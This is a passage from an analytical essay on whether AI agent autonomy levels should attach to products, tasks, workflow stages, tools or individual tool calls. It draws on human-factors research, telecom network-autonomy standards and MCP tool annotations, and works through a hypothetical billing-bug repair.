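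It is also not always clear what counts as one product. OpenAI has five entries in the index, with ChatGPT Agent listed separately from ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presents it as an "agent mode" that users can select during any ChatGPT conversation. The mode combines abilities from Operator and deep research. Staufer and colleagues had therefore already divided a product into modes, but they didn't do so consistently. Deep research has no entry of its own, and the ChatGPT entry stops at L2 even though deep research ranges from L3 to L5.

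Some of the ranges come from missing information or from the scale itself, and would remain with a different unit. But the modes of Claude Code and the two phases of enterprise platforms suggest that a product is too large a unit to have one level. The type of product is still informative, since a browser agent is more likely than an ordinary chatbot to act without consulting anyone.

### The case for classifying products

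The practical argument for assigning autonomy levels to products is that people buy, sell and regulate products. A company choosing an agent compares a few named products, often before it knows every task it will use them for. A regulator needs to address its requirements to someone, and a product has a developer with a legal identity. Researchers compiling an index need a list they can finish, and filling in 45 fields for each of 30 products already took seven annotators.

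Safety documents are also often about products, so assigning autonomy levels to products makes it possible to compare autonomy with disclosure. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy" and that only four of these disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model. This useful finding would be hard to obtain from a list of individual tasks or tool calls. However, the four include Codex, whose range is L1 to L3, so the 13 can't all be products that reach L4. Even counting highly autonomous products requires deciding how to treat ranges.

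Product levels could also influence what developers build. Interface argues that if Level 5 agents faced a stricter standard of care, developers might prefer to sell Level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before financial transactions. This incentive works only if the level applies to something the developer controls. A developer can add an approval step to its product, but it can't control every task customers give the product.

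A product's level could also warn users who don't expect the product to act at all. Staufer and colleagues point out that a user can ask ordinary questions (L1) and start autonomous actions on the web (L4) from the same chat window, so they may not anticipate that a request will have real consequences. For this warning, the product's highest level matters more than a precise level for each task.

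Of the four tests drawn from driving features, the product does best on the number of units, since a buyer can keep track of a few products. A product can usually be identified in advance, although companies can merge or rename products whenever they like. It does badly on the requirement that a unit have one level of autonomy throughout. Responsibility is clear enough when one developer sells a finished agent, but less so for enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed enterprise agent as made jointly by the platform's provider and the business that configures the agent, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

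Suppose the software company in the billing case bought its agent as a finished product. A product-level description could have been quite helpful before the purchase. If one product can send emails without approval and a competing product always requires it, only the first could send 200 messages that nobody has read. The company could understand why that matters without having or foreseeing a billing bug.

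After the purchase, the engineer's manager can't use the same description to find out how the repair went. The engineer ran the database migration personally because of how the company had set up the agent. Another customer could let the same product run migrations unattended, and the product's autonomy level would be the same.

The product's level would be no more help in a dispute about liability. If the emails contained wrong figures, Interface's approach would suggest that the developer was responsible, because the agent wrote and sent them without giving the engineer a chance to check them. If the migration damaged customer records, it would suggest that the engineer or the company was responsible, because a person decided to run the commands. The product is the same in both cases, and so is the engineer's original request.

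## The task as the unit

A product's level says little about the billing repair because the engineer's role changed from one piece of work to the next. An obvious remedy is to give each piece of work its own level. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right division of roles between a person and an agent depends on the work.
2. A general-purpose agent does many kinds of work.
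3. Autonomy levels therefore belong to tasks.

The second premise is easy to support. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found over 3,000 different work tasks in a million conversations with Claude from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

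The first premise is plausible, since tasks differ in how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could catch it. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that one level won't suit everything an agent does, and a smaller unit, such as a single action, might work better than the task. The first premise is also about the level an agent should have, whereas a classification records the level it has. If a company unwisely let its agent do everything at L5, one level for the whole agent would be accurate. Per-task levels are useful only where the design gives people different roles in different tasks.

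### From a single decision to a hierarchy of tasks

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, originally assigned levels of automation to very small tasks. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels. At level 1, the person makes every decision without help. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

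The title of their table limited these levels to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The original table ran to three pages and showed who performed each function in the decision: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting on it. Later researchers usually reproduced a condensed version and came to apply it to everything complex systems do. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

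In the billing repair, the scale works well for the release, which is at level 5 because the agent proceeds once the engineer approves. It can't classify "deal with the consequences" because that involves many decisions.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, extended the idea to larger pieces of work by redefining a level of automation as "a pattern of task-based roles and authorizations". In their approach, the person and the machine share a model of the work that divides each task into smaller tasks, and the person can delegate at any point in this hierarchy.

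Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an aircraft that has to fly over a target and photograph it. The supervisor can delegate each part of the mission with a different degree of authority:

- **Getting airborne (approval):** the machine submits a plan and waits for a yes.
- **Flying to the target (full):** the machine decides and acts without having to report.
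- **Photographing the target (recommend):** the machine proposes a course of action, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it.
- **Ending the mission (inform):** the machine acts and then reports what it did.

Miller's scale has three other degrees. With "override" authority the machine acts unless the supervisor steps in, with "monitor" it only comments on the supervisor's work, and with "none" the supervisor hasn't delegated the task at all.

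The size of the delegated task also matters. An assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy, in Miller's view, than one who needs to be told which website to use and whether to book a hotel. On the L1 to L5 scale, however, an agent working unsupervised is at L5 for its task whether it reads some files or handles a whole repair, although the user delegates far more with the repair.

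Miller and colleagues built part of this approach into Playbook, an interface modelled on a sports team's book of plays. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator could pick a play such as "Airfield Denial", supply a target and a few locations, and leave the rest to the planning software. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who wanted more control could work down the hierarchy and specify individual steps. However, Playbook mostly varied which tasks the operator delegated and kept the degree of authority constant. Varying the authority for each subtask was a proposed extension.

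More recent work supports mixing levels within one mission. *Designing by Degree* (2026) compared three ways of dividing control of an uncrewed naval vessel, and domain experts found a mixture of levels more realistic than uniform delegation. But the levels varied between stages of a decision, so the result supports using the stage as the unit at least as much as the task.

Playbook relied on a hierarchy that designers had written in advance. The hierarchy divides an airfield denial mission into an ingress, an attack and an egress, and a trained pilot knows the same divisions. Nobody has written an equivalent hierarchy for the billing repair. The plan the agent drafts in step 1 is a partial substitute, because the engineer can change it before the work begins. But it covers only this repair, and the agent may depart from it as soon as a test fails.

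### The Human Agency Scale

The best evidence for the first premise comes from a survey of American workers. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, devised a Human Agency Scale that grades tasks by how much human involvement they need:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
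- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

The scale runs in the opposite direction to autonomy levels, so H1 leaves the most to the agent.

Shao and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do. They chose tasks over occupations because the tasks within one job can differ greatly. They also preferred work with several steps, such as analysing a borrower's finances to judge the risk of a loan, to very small activities, such as "translate information". They selected tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month, then kept the occupations with ten or more respondents. This left 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

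Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own occupations. Each worker first described their job in a short spoken interview. They considered characteristics such as a task's uncertainty and the expertise it involved before rating how much collaboration with an AI system it would need. Separately, 52 AI experts rated the same tasks according to what was technically feasible, with at least two experts per task.

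The workers and the experts gave the same grade to only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and less on about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts gave mostly H1 grades to 16 occupations, including computer programmers, but mostly H4 to IT project managers, who work in the same sector. Tasks at H5 tended to involve communication between people.

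These results support the first premise, since neither group thought one grade would suit all tasks. But they also suggest that the task alone doesn't determine the right division of roles, since workers and experts would otherwise probably agree more often. Some of the disagreement may arise because workers rated what they wanted, while experts rated what was possible. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

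A grade on this scale describes AI's capability on a task, not the autonomy level of any particular agent. H4, for example, means that AI can't complete the task without help. The experts' grades describe the AI of early 2025, so many of them would probably be lower now.

### Autonomy scores in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures autonomy in actual use. Appel and colleagues defined autonomy as the degree to which users delegate decisions to Claude, and had Claude score each conversation from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.4. A request to translate a paragraph into French gets a low score even if the user does nothing further, because it leaves little to decide. This definition is closer to IMDA's broader definition of autonomy than to Feng and colleagues' five roles.

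The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), sorts conversations by their main output, such as an email or a presentation. Autonomy varied with the type of work. It was lowest for calculations, translations and answers to questions, and highest for apps, websites, games and presentations.

Autonomy also varies between products when the task is the same. Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of this gap arose because users delegated more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest because they asked for different outputs. For example, to produce a blog post, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took one prompt. Better models don't fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26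 points among conversations that used Anthropic's Sonnet models.

"Writing a blog post" therefore has no autonomy level, although "writing a blog post in Claude Code" might have one. Similarly, in driving, staying in a lane has no level until a manufacturer designs a feature that does it.

The Economic Index gives each conversation one autonomy score, but Appel and colleagues found that 9% of conversations contained more than one task. For requests from other companies' software, they scored each prompt and response separately, even in the middle of a longer exchange. The billing repair might therefore get one score or dozens, depending on how the company connected to the model.

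### Where a task begins and ends

The main objection to per-task levels is that tasks have no natural boundaries. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition in which cars were meant to complete a course with no human help. Some could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were at best semi-autonomous on the course. If the task had been to follow an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous. A car that completed the course might still be far from autonomous at going to the store for groceries. Johnson and colleagues conclude that "virtually any machine" could count as fully autonomous if its task were small enough.

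Their example mostly concerns what the cars were able to do, but the same problem affects levels based on roles. "Fix the bug and deal with its consequences" could be one task, eight or over 200. As a single task, the repair doesn't fit any level well. The agent plans and does most of the work while asking about priorities, which suggests L3, but the engineer also takes direct control of the migration, which L3 rules out. Smaller tasks are easier to classify, but the overall result depends on how someone divides the work:

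| Division of the repair | Levels | Tasks at L5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks: fix the code (steps 1–5), put the fix live (6–7), tell the customers (8) | L3, L2, L5 | 1 of 3 |
| The original eight steps | L3, L5, L5, L5, L5, L1, L4, L5 | 5 of 8 |
| Ten tasks: as above, but with steps 6 and 7 each split in two | L3, L5, L5, L5, L5, L5, engineer alone, L5, L4, L5 | 7 of 10 |
| The original steps, with each email as a separate task | As in the eight steps, but with 200 emails at L5 | 204 of 207 |

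The agent and the engineer do the same things in every row. A vendor could count the emails separately to make its agent sound highly autonomous, or use the three larger tasks to sound cautious.

The ten-task version also removes the only L1. In the original step 6, the agent suggests commands and the engineer decides whether to run them. If writing and running the commands are separate tasks, the agent does the first alone, at L5, and the engineer does the second alone. Almost any shared task can be split this way until each part belongs entirely to the agent or entirely to the person, and the levels in between disappear. Those levels are the most informative because they describe how the two work together.

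Agents also create subtasks that nobody listed and so nobody gave a level. Suppose the tests in step 5 fail because they need sample invoices, and the agent writes a program to generate some. Miller's default is that a subtask has the same authority as the task above it, unless a policy sets a limit. For example, a standing rule might require human approval for any release of weapons, whatever the mission. The billing company could adopt a similar rule that any subtask involving live customer data stays at L1. Generating the sample invoices would then be at L5 like the rest of step 5, unless the agent tried to copy them from real customers.

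Another difficulty is that tasks affect one another. Johnson and colleagues argue that automating one part of a job changes the other parts, so it isn't safe to treat them as separable. At step 6 the engineer has full control over the migration, but the commands have to match code that the agent edited at L5 without the engineer's involvement. The agent also chose which commands to suggest. An engineer who hasn't followed the earlier work may have little basis for refusing them, and the L1 rating doesn't reflect this.

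### Three ways to fix the boundaries

One option is to count each request as one task. Requests are easy to find in a log, and each usually has an identifiable author. But the engineer made only one request, so this rule produces the single large task that no level fits. Asking for each step separately would have produced eight tasks. The rule also makes products hard to compare, because a blog post might be 13 tasks in a chat and one in Claude Code. Request size is a poor way to define the unit because handing over a large piece of work in one request is part of what makes an agent autonomous, as Miller's travel example shows.

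Another possibility is to define tasks by what the agent delivers, as the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index does when it sorts conversations by output. The billing repair has four main results: corrected code, corrected customer records, a live release and a batch of emails. A manager could understand this short list without knowing how the agent works. But a set of draft commands is also an output, and counting it would bring back the problem of the vanishing L1. The rule therefore needs to count only results that change something people outside the work rely on, such as customer records. This excludes draft commands, which nobody relies on until the engineer runs them.

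The boundaries could also follow responsibility, with a new task wherever the person's role changes. This would combine steps 2 to 5 and leave the other steps separate, for five tasks in all. Each would have one level throughout, which is one of the tests from driving. The rule is circular, like SAE J3016's definition of a feature, but this matters less where something enforces the boundary. In the billing case, the company can enforce the boundary before the release with an approval gate. The boundary after planning is less definite because the point where the questions stop may depend only on the model. A strict reading would also split step 6 where the agent hands its commands to the engineer.

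A combination of the second and third rules works better than either alone. The company could start with the results that other people rely on, then divide one further only if the person's role changes at a point that the software enforces. This gives four tasks:

- **Changing code:** L3, because the agent asks about priorities and then does the work.
- **Changing live customer records:** L1.
- **Releasing software:** L4.
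- **Writing to customers:** L5.

The company could write this list before it discovers any bug, since the same four kinds of task would come up in many other requests. It would still have to decide how the agent should change level when it moves between tasks, and the list would grow as the agent took on new work.

Task boundaries can be useful without being natural, like the boundaries of driving features. "L5" is clear only when it comes with a task, as in "L5 for writing to customers about billing errors." Johnson and colleagues' objection is a good reason to name the task along with the level, but it doesn't show that the level is meaningless once the task is named.

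Comparing agents from different vendors is harder, because each vendor could define tasks in the way that suits it. An independent list such as O*NET would prevent this, but its entries describe human jobs and are sometimes too broad. Appel and colleagues note that a "debugging" task in O*NET could mean correcting a small error in one function or reorganising an entire codebase. A company might let an agent do the first on its own but insist on approving the second.

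## The workflow and its stages as the unit

Even a well-defined task can divide work between a person and an agent in more than one way. In the database migration, the agent works out the commands alone, but the task's L1 rating describes only the engineer's part. The company can keep such a task whole and give each stage its own level, creating a stage profile.

Profiles are easiest to apply to a workflow, a sequence of tasks arranged in advance. A company's monthly payroll run is a workflow, but the improvised billing repair mostly isn't.

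### Four stages with a level each

The standard version comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four types, based on a simple account of how people process information:

- **Information acquisition** is collecting data. At a low level, a machine might point a sensor where the operator directs it. At a higher level, it might filter the data and show the operator only part of it.
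- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean. A machine might extend a trend into the future or, at a higher level, combine several measurements into one assessment.
- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do. Here they used a version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.
- **Action implementation** is carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples the pages has taken over more of this stage than one that only prints them.

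Each type has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be high on one and low on another.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers choose levels of automation. A designer proposes a level for each stage and first considers the effects on the person, including mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system), complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and revises the levels if necessary. For air traffic control, they supported high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information if the equipment was reliable. In risky situations, however, they thought the computer should go no further than suggesting a decision.

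A profile can also record the levels that a system already has. Feng and colleagues' L1 to L5 can serve as the scale for each stage, with a 0 added for stages that the person handles alone. Two arrangements for the billing emails show what the four numbers add:

- **5-5-1-1:** The agent finds the overcharged customers and calculates their refunds without supervision. The engineer decides what to offer and sends the emails, with the agent helping on request.
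- **1-1-5-5:** The engineer finds the customers and calculates the refunds, with the agent helping on request. The agent then decides what to offer and sends the emails, and the engineer can only stop the run.

Both profiles average 3, but L3 would describe neither well, since the agent doesn't consult the engineer along the way. Their risks also differ. With 5-5-1-1, the agent may miscalculate a refund, but a person has a chance to notice before any customer hears about it. With 1-1-5-5, a person has gone over the figures, but the agent could still promise customers something the company never agreed to.

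### Evidence that the stage matters

The main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A condition counted as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage or automated a later stage. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated the correlation (from −1 to 1) between the two rankings and averaged it across experiments.

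| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

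Six of the experiments compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also helped choose the response. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Performance after a failure therefore seems to suffer mostly when automation goes from supporting analysis to supporting decisions. This is probably because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of what is happening, so they are better prepared to take over.

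However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The researchers also looked for this boundary after seeing the main results.

The meta-analysis can't be used to rank the two email profiles either. One has more automation in the early stages and the other in the later stages, so deciding which is more automated overall would require a common measure for different stages. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison. The boundary result counts against 1-1-5-5, but an engineer who had calculated the refunds by hand might know the accounts well enough to recover quickly from a mistake. The evidence is stronger for recording decisions separately from analysis than for any particular way of adding the four numbers.

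### The 2018 debate about levels

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop an earlier set of automation levels, wrote the lead article for a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on models of how people and automation interact. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes his position and most of the replies. Kaber wanted more detailed frameworks that describe how people respond to each level. For the SAE driving levels, this would mean stating the likely effects on a driver's workload, performance and awareness, in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

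Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that more detail would help. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, reduced it once and made no difference twice. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators had better situation awareness with more automation. They accepted that levels might predict performance in simple laboratory tasks, but found little evidence that levels do so in complex work.

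They also gave examples of practitioners who had tried levels and given up on them. Several airlines started with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots, but later dropped them because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did.

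The airlines' experience is a stronger argument against a single level than against a profile. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that researchers could use a separate scale for each stage or function, but they worry that every situation would then need its own description, leaving designers with no general predictions to use. This is a fair objection to profiles as a theory of human performance, but a weaker one to profiles as a classification, because "5-5-1-0" can accurately record who does what in the migration even if it doesn't predict how well the engineer will perform.

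Among the other contributors, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's summary, Miller thought that separate levels could reveal some causes of good and bad performance but left out details that designers need. Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) supports Kaber's position and calls for more studies of people at work.

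Jamieson and Skraaning published a fuller study of nuclear operators in 2019 and concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. The automation helped operators follow procedures, and the failure was in a plant valve rather than in the automation. One would expect working automation to help operators deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and called its relevance there an open question. None of these experiments involved AI agents, so the same caution applies to them.

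### How telecom companies combine the stages

The most developed use of stages in software is in telecommunications, where companies grade how far their networks run themselves. *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), also known as Y.3173, is a recommendation from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It sets out several dimensions for grading networks and a basic evaluation method. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from 3GPP, the partnership that writes standards for mobile networks, has a more explicit scheme that sorts the tasks in a workflow into five categories. Four of them closely match the stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. The fifth is "intent handling", which 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines as translating what an operator or customer wants into detailed instructions and checking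 whether the network has achieved it.

| Level | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2 | Both | Both | People | System | People |
| 3 | System | Both | Both | System | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

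Each level is a short name for the profile in its row. The system takes over execution completely at Level 2 but doesn't make all the decisions until Level 4. "Both" can describe very different ways of sharing the work, because 3GPP leaves the pattern of collaboration to each scenario. A system that asks an engineer to approve every decision could get the same entry as one that asks only about priorities.

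ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025), a 3GPP report that the European standards body published, explains how to find a network's level of autonomy. The evaluator first specifies what to evaluate, such as the workflow for improving radio coverage in one part of the network. The evaluator then matches this workflow to a standard list of tasks, works out who performs each task, and compares the answers with the definitions of the levels.

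In ETSI's example, the system collects coverage data, identifies problems, narrows down their location and finds their causes, all under rules that people have specified. It also carries out adjustments by itself, but people choose them and do everything else. Awareness and analysis are therefore labelled "both", execution is labelled "system", and decision and intent handling are labelled "people", which matches the row for Level 2.

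The procedure does not average the categories, and an average could be misleading. Suppose an evaluator gave each category 0 points for "people", 1 for "both" and 2 for "system". ETSI's example would get 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4, the same total as the Level 2 row. If the system took over awareness and analysis completely while people still made every decision, the total would be 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6. That is the Level 3 total, although at Level 3 the system shares in decisions. This network matches no row exactly, and it would stay at Level 2 if it had to meet every requirement of a level. ETSI's general procedure has no rule for such mismatches.

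ETSI describes a numerical score for distinguishing networks at the same level. It recommends against standardizing the score within 3GPP because the calculation depends on the evaluator's purpose. It also lets an evaluator derive a level for a group of scenarios or a whole network from the individual results, but gives no formula.

*Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (2023), from the telecom industry association TM Forum, sets out a method for grading processes and the tasks within them. When companies presented their first results in June 2024, they found that the questionnaires needed more work before the scores could be compared. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* reports that the association then published two standard questionnaires, one for managing faults in radio networks and one for core networks, and that most of the original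 participants repeated their evaluations. Comparable scores therefore required agreement on the workflow as well as the levels.

Once companies have scores, they tend to average them anyway. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, which draws on research with TM Forum, gives an average level of 1.9 across network domains. That average may help track the industry's progress, but it can't show whether people still make the decisions in any particular network. Companies may also rate themselves too generously, and all 45 results in Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* are self-assessments.

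### Stages inside an agent's loop

An AI agent can go through all four stages many times a minute. While fixing the billing bug, it might read a test error (acquisition), infer that the software rounds tax incorrectly (analysis), choose a function to change (decision) and edit it (action). It then runs the tests again and starts another cycle. One profile covers all the cycles, however many there are, if the engineer's role is the same in each. For this part of the repair, that profile would be 5-5-5-5.

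The stages are hard to tell apart because an agent often gathers information by acting. Running a test, for example, is an action meant to find something out, but a badly written test could alter real customer records. One solution is to classify each step by its effects, so that only steps that change nothing count as information acquisition. The test would then count as an action if it could write to the live database, even if the agent ran it only to learn something.

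Analysis and decision are even harder to separate. A model can interpret an error and select its next tool call in a single output, so the engineer cannot step in between. Yet this is the boundary where the meta-analysis found the greatest harms. The company can create a pause by instructing the agent to present options and wait, or by making the software hold certain tool calls until someone approves them. Holding the tool call is more reliable, but by then the agent has already chosen, and the engineer can only accept or reject its choice.

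Profiles work reasonably well for individual steps of the billing repair:

| Step | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Migrate the production database | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Deploy | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8. Email 200 customers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The migration no longer needs to be split into two tasks, because the profile separates the agent's suggestions from the engineer's execution of them. For the release, the profile shows that the engineer approves the decision and the agent carries it out. The migration's first two ratings, both 5, show that the engineer depends on the agent's earlier work, which the L1 rating left out. This makes the decision level of 1 less reassuring than it would be if the first two ratings were also 1.

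A single profile for the whole repair would be much less useful, because the decision level ranges from 1 to 5 and the action level from 0 to 5, so the original problem returns in two of the four columns. Giving every step its own profile would solve this, but describing one request would then take 32 numbers.

### Fixed and improvised workflows

Suppose the company makes refunds a nightly routine. A program lists the accounts with suspicious charges, and the agent investigates each one and proposes an amount. A clerk approves or rejects the refund, and the payment system issues it if approved. The profile is 5-5-4-5, counting the program, agent and payment system together as the machine. It is the same every night, and the company can write it down before the first run. The clerk's approval is also a fixed step, because the payment system doesn't issue a refund without it.

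The agent can still improvise within this workflow. It might read two files for one account and 20 for another, or settle on a different cause halfway through. None of this affects the profile as long as the agent has read-only access and can pass on only a proposed amount. The handover between stages has to stay fixed, and the company controls that.

The original repair has few such handovers. If the agent suspects that the wrong charges came from the bank's data, it might email the bank to ask. The email gathers information but also discloses a problem to an outsider, and nobody decided in advance which stage it belongs to. The engineer could work out a profile from the log afterwards, but it would describe what happened in one run, not how the company designed the agent's role.

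For improvised work, the company could instead let the agent read and analyse freely but require approval before it changes anything or contacts anyone. This single rule amounts to 5-5-4-5 for every request, including unforeseen kinds of work. The engineer would have to approve each code edit as well as the release and the emails, which may be more interruption than the company wants. The rule also works only if the software can recognize which tool calls make changes or send information out.

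## The tool and the single action as the unit

A company that requires approval before an agent changes anything or contacts anyone has to decide which actions need it. It could decide by tool, so that the agent reads files freely but always asks before using email. It could also judge each use of a tool separately. The two units are easy to confuse because a word like "email" can mean either the tool or a single use of it.

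### A tool and a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Its developer kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current version of the standard, separates listing a tool from calling it. The list gives each tool's name, description and the kinds of input it accepts. A call names one tool and fills in the inputs. In the billing repair, the email sender is a tool, and sending 200 particular customers a particular message is a tool call.

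Assigning levels to tools does well on two of the tests from driving. There may be only a few dozen tools on the list, and a company can identify them before the agent starts work. It does badly on the requirement that each unit have one level throughout. The same email tool can send a test message to the engineer or a refund offer to every customer, and the company may want approval only for the refund offer.

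The standard's advice on approval applies to individual tool calls. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. Without seeing the inputs, the engineer would be approving the use of email in general.

### What tool annotations record

MCP also lets a tool's provider attach four annotations describing the tool's effects. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, and the last two columns apply them to tools the billing agent might have. A shell tool runs whatever command the agent gives it.

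| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Email sender | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | False | False |
| Destructive | It may destroy or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | False | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | False | False |
| Open-world | It may interact with outside parties, such as websites | True | True | True |

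The annotations describe what a tool does, but the user's role depends on how the application uses them. For example, an application might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one, according to a March blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

That policy would fail for the billing emails. Sending an email only adds a message to someone's inbox, so "destructive: false" is a fair description, yet nobody can take the message back. The open-world annotation covers email but also harmless web searches. To separate the two, an application would have to look for tools that are open-world and not read-only.

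The annotations are also only hints. Under the standard, applications should not rely on them unless they trust the provider, and many providers leave them out. A missing annotation defaults to the worst case, although applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. Even an honest provider doesn't know where a customer will use the tool, and so can't know whether "outside" means beyond one laptop or beyond a company's network.

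### Why a shell or browser has no single level

The shell's values in the table are the defaults, so annotating the shell adds no information. A shell command can list files, delete them, or send them to another computer. Similarly, a click in a browser may open a help page or confirm a payment. MCP's documentation includes a smaller example, a tool called "execute_sql" that runs any database query the model writes. A query might count the overcharged customers or erase them.

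One response is to describe each call instead of each tool. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting an application send the intended inputs before making a call and get back a description of that call. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed annotations that change between calls as an open question.

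Sometimes even the inputs aren't enough to tell whether an action is safe. The coding-tool company Cursor points out that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file, so its automatic reviewer can open the file before deciding.

People also find it hard to define safe groups of shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

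A product can use different units for different tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which tools that can't change anything run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can review them through version control. Shell commands and most other actions get individual checks. This seems sensible, because a single level for the whole tool works well for a file reader but badly for a shell.

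### Reversibility and consequence

Whether someone can reverse an action matters more than whether it is destructive in MCP's sense. But "reversible" is vague without some further details:

- **By whom:** The engineer can restore an edited file without help. If the agent pays a refund into the wrong account, the company needs the bank or the recipient to return the money.
- **At what cost:** Restoring a customer database from a backup may take hours and erase the orders that arrived after the backup.
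- **Within what time:** A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to fix a mistake that it discovers two months later.

The time limit makes prompt detection important. An action that anyone could undo during the first hour is irreversible in practice if nobody looks at the result until the next day.

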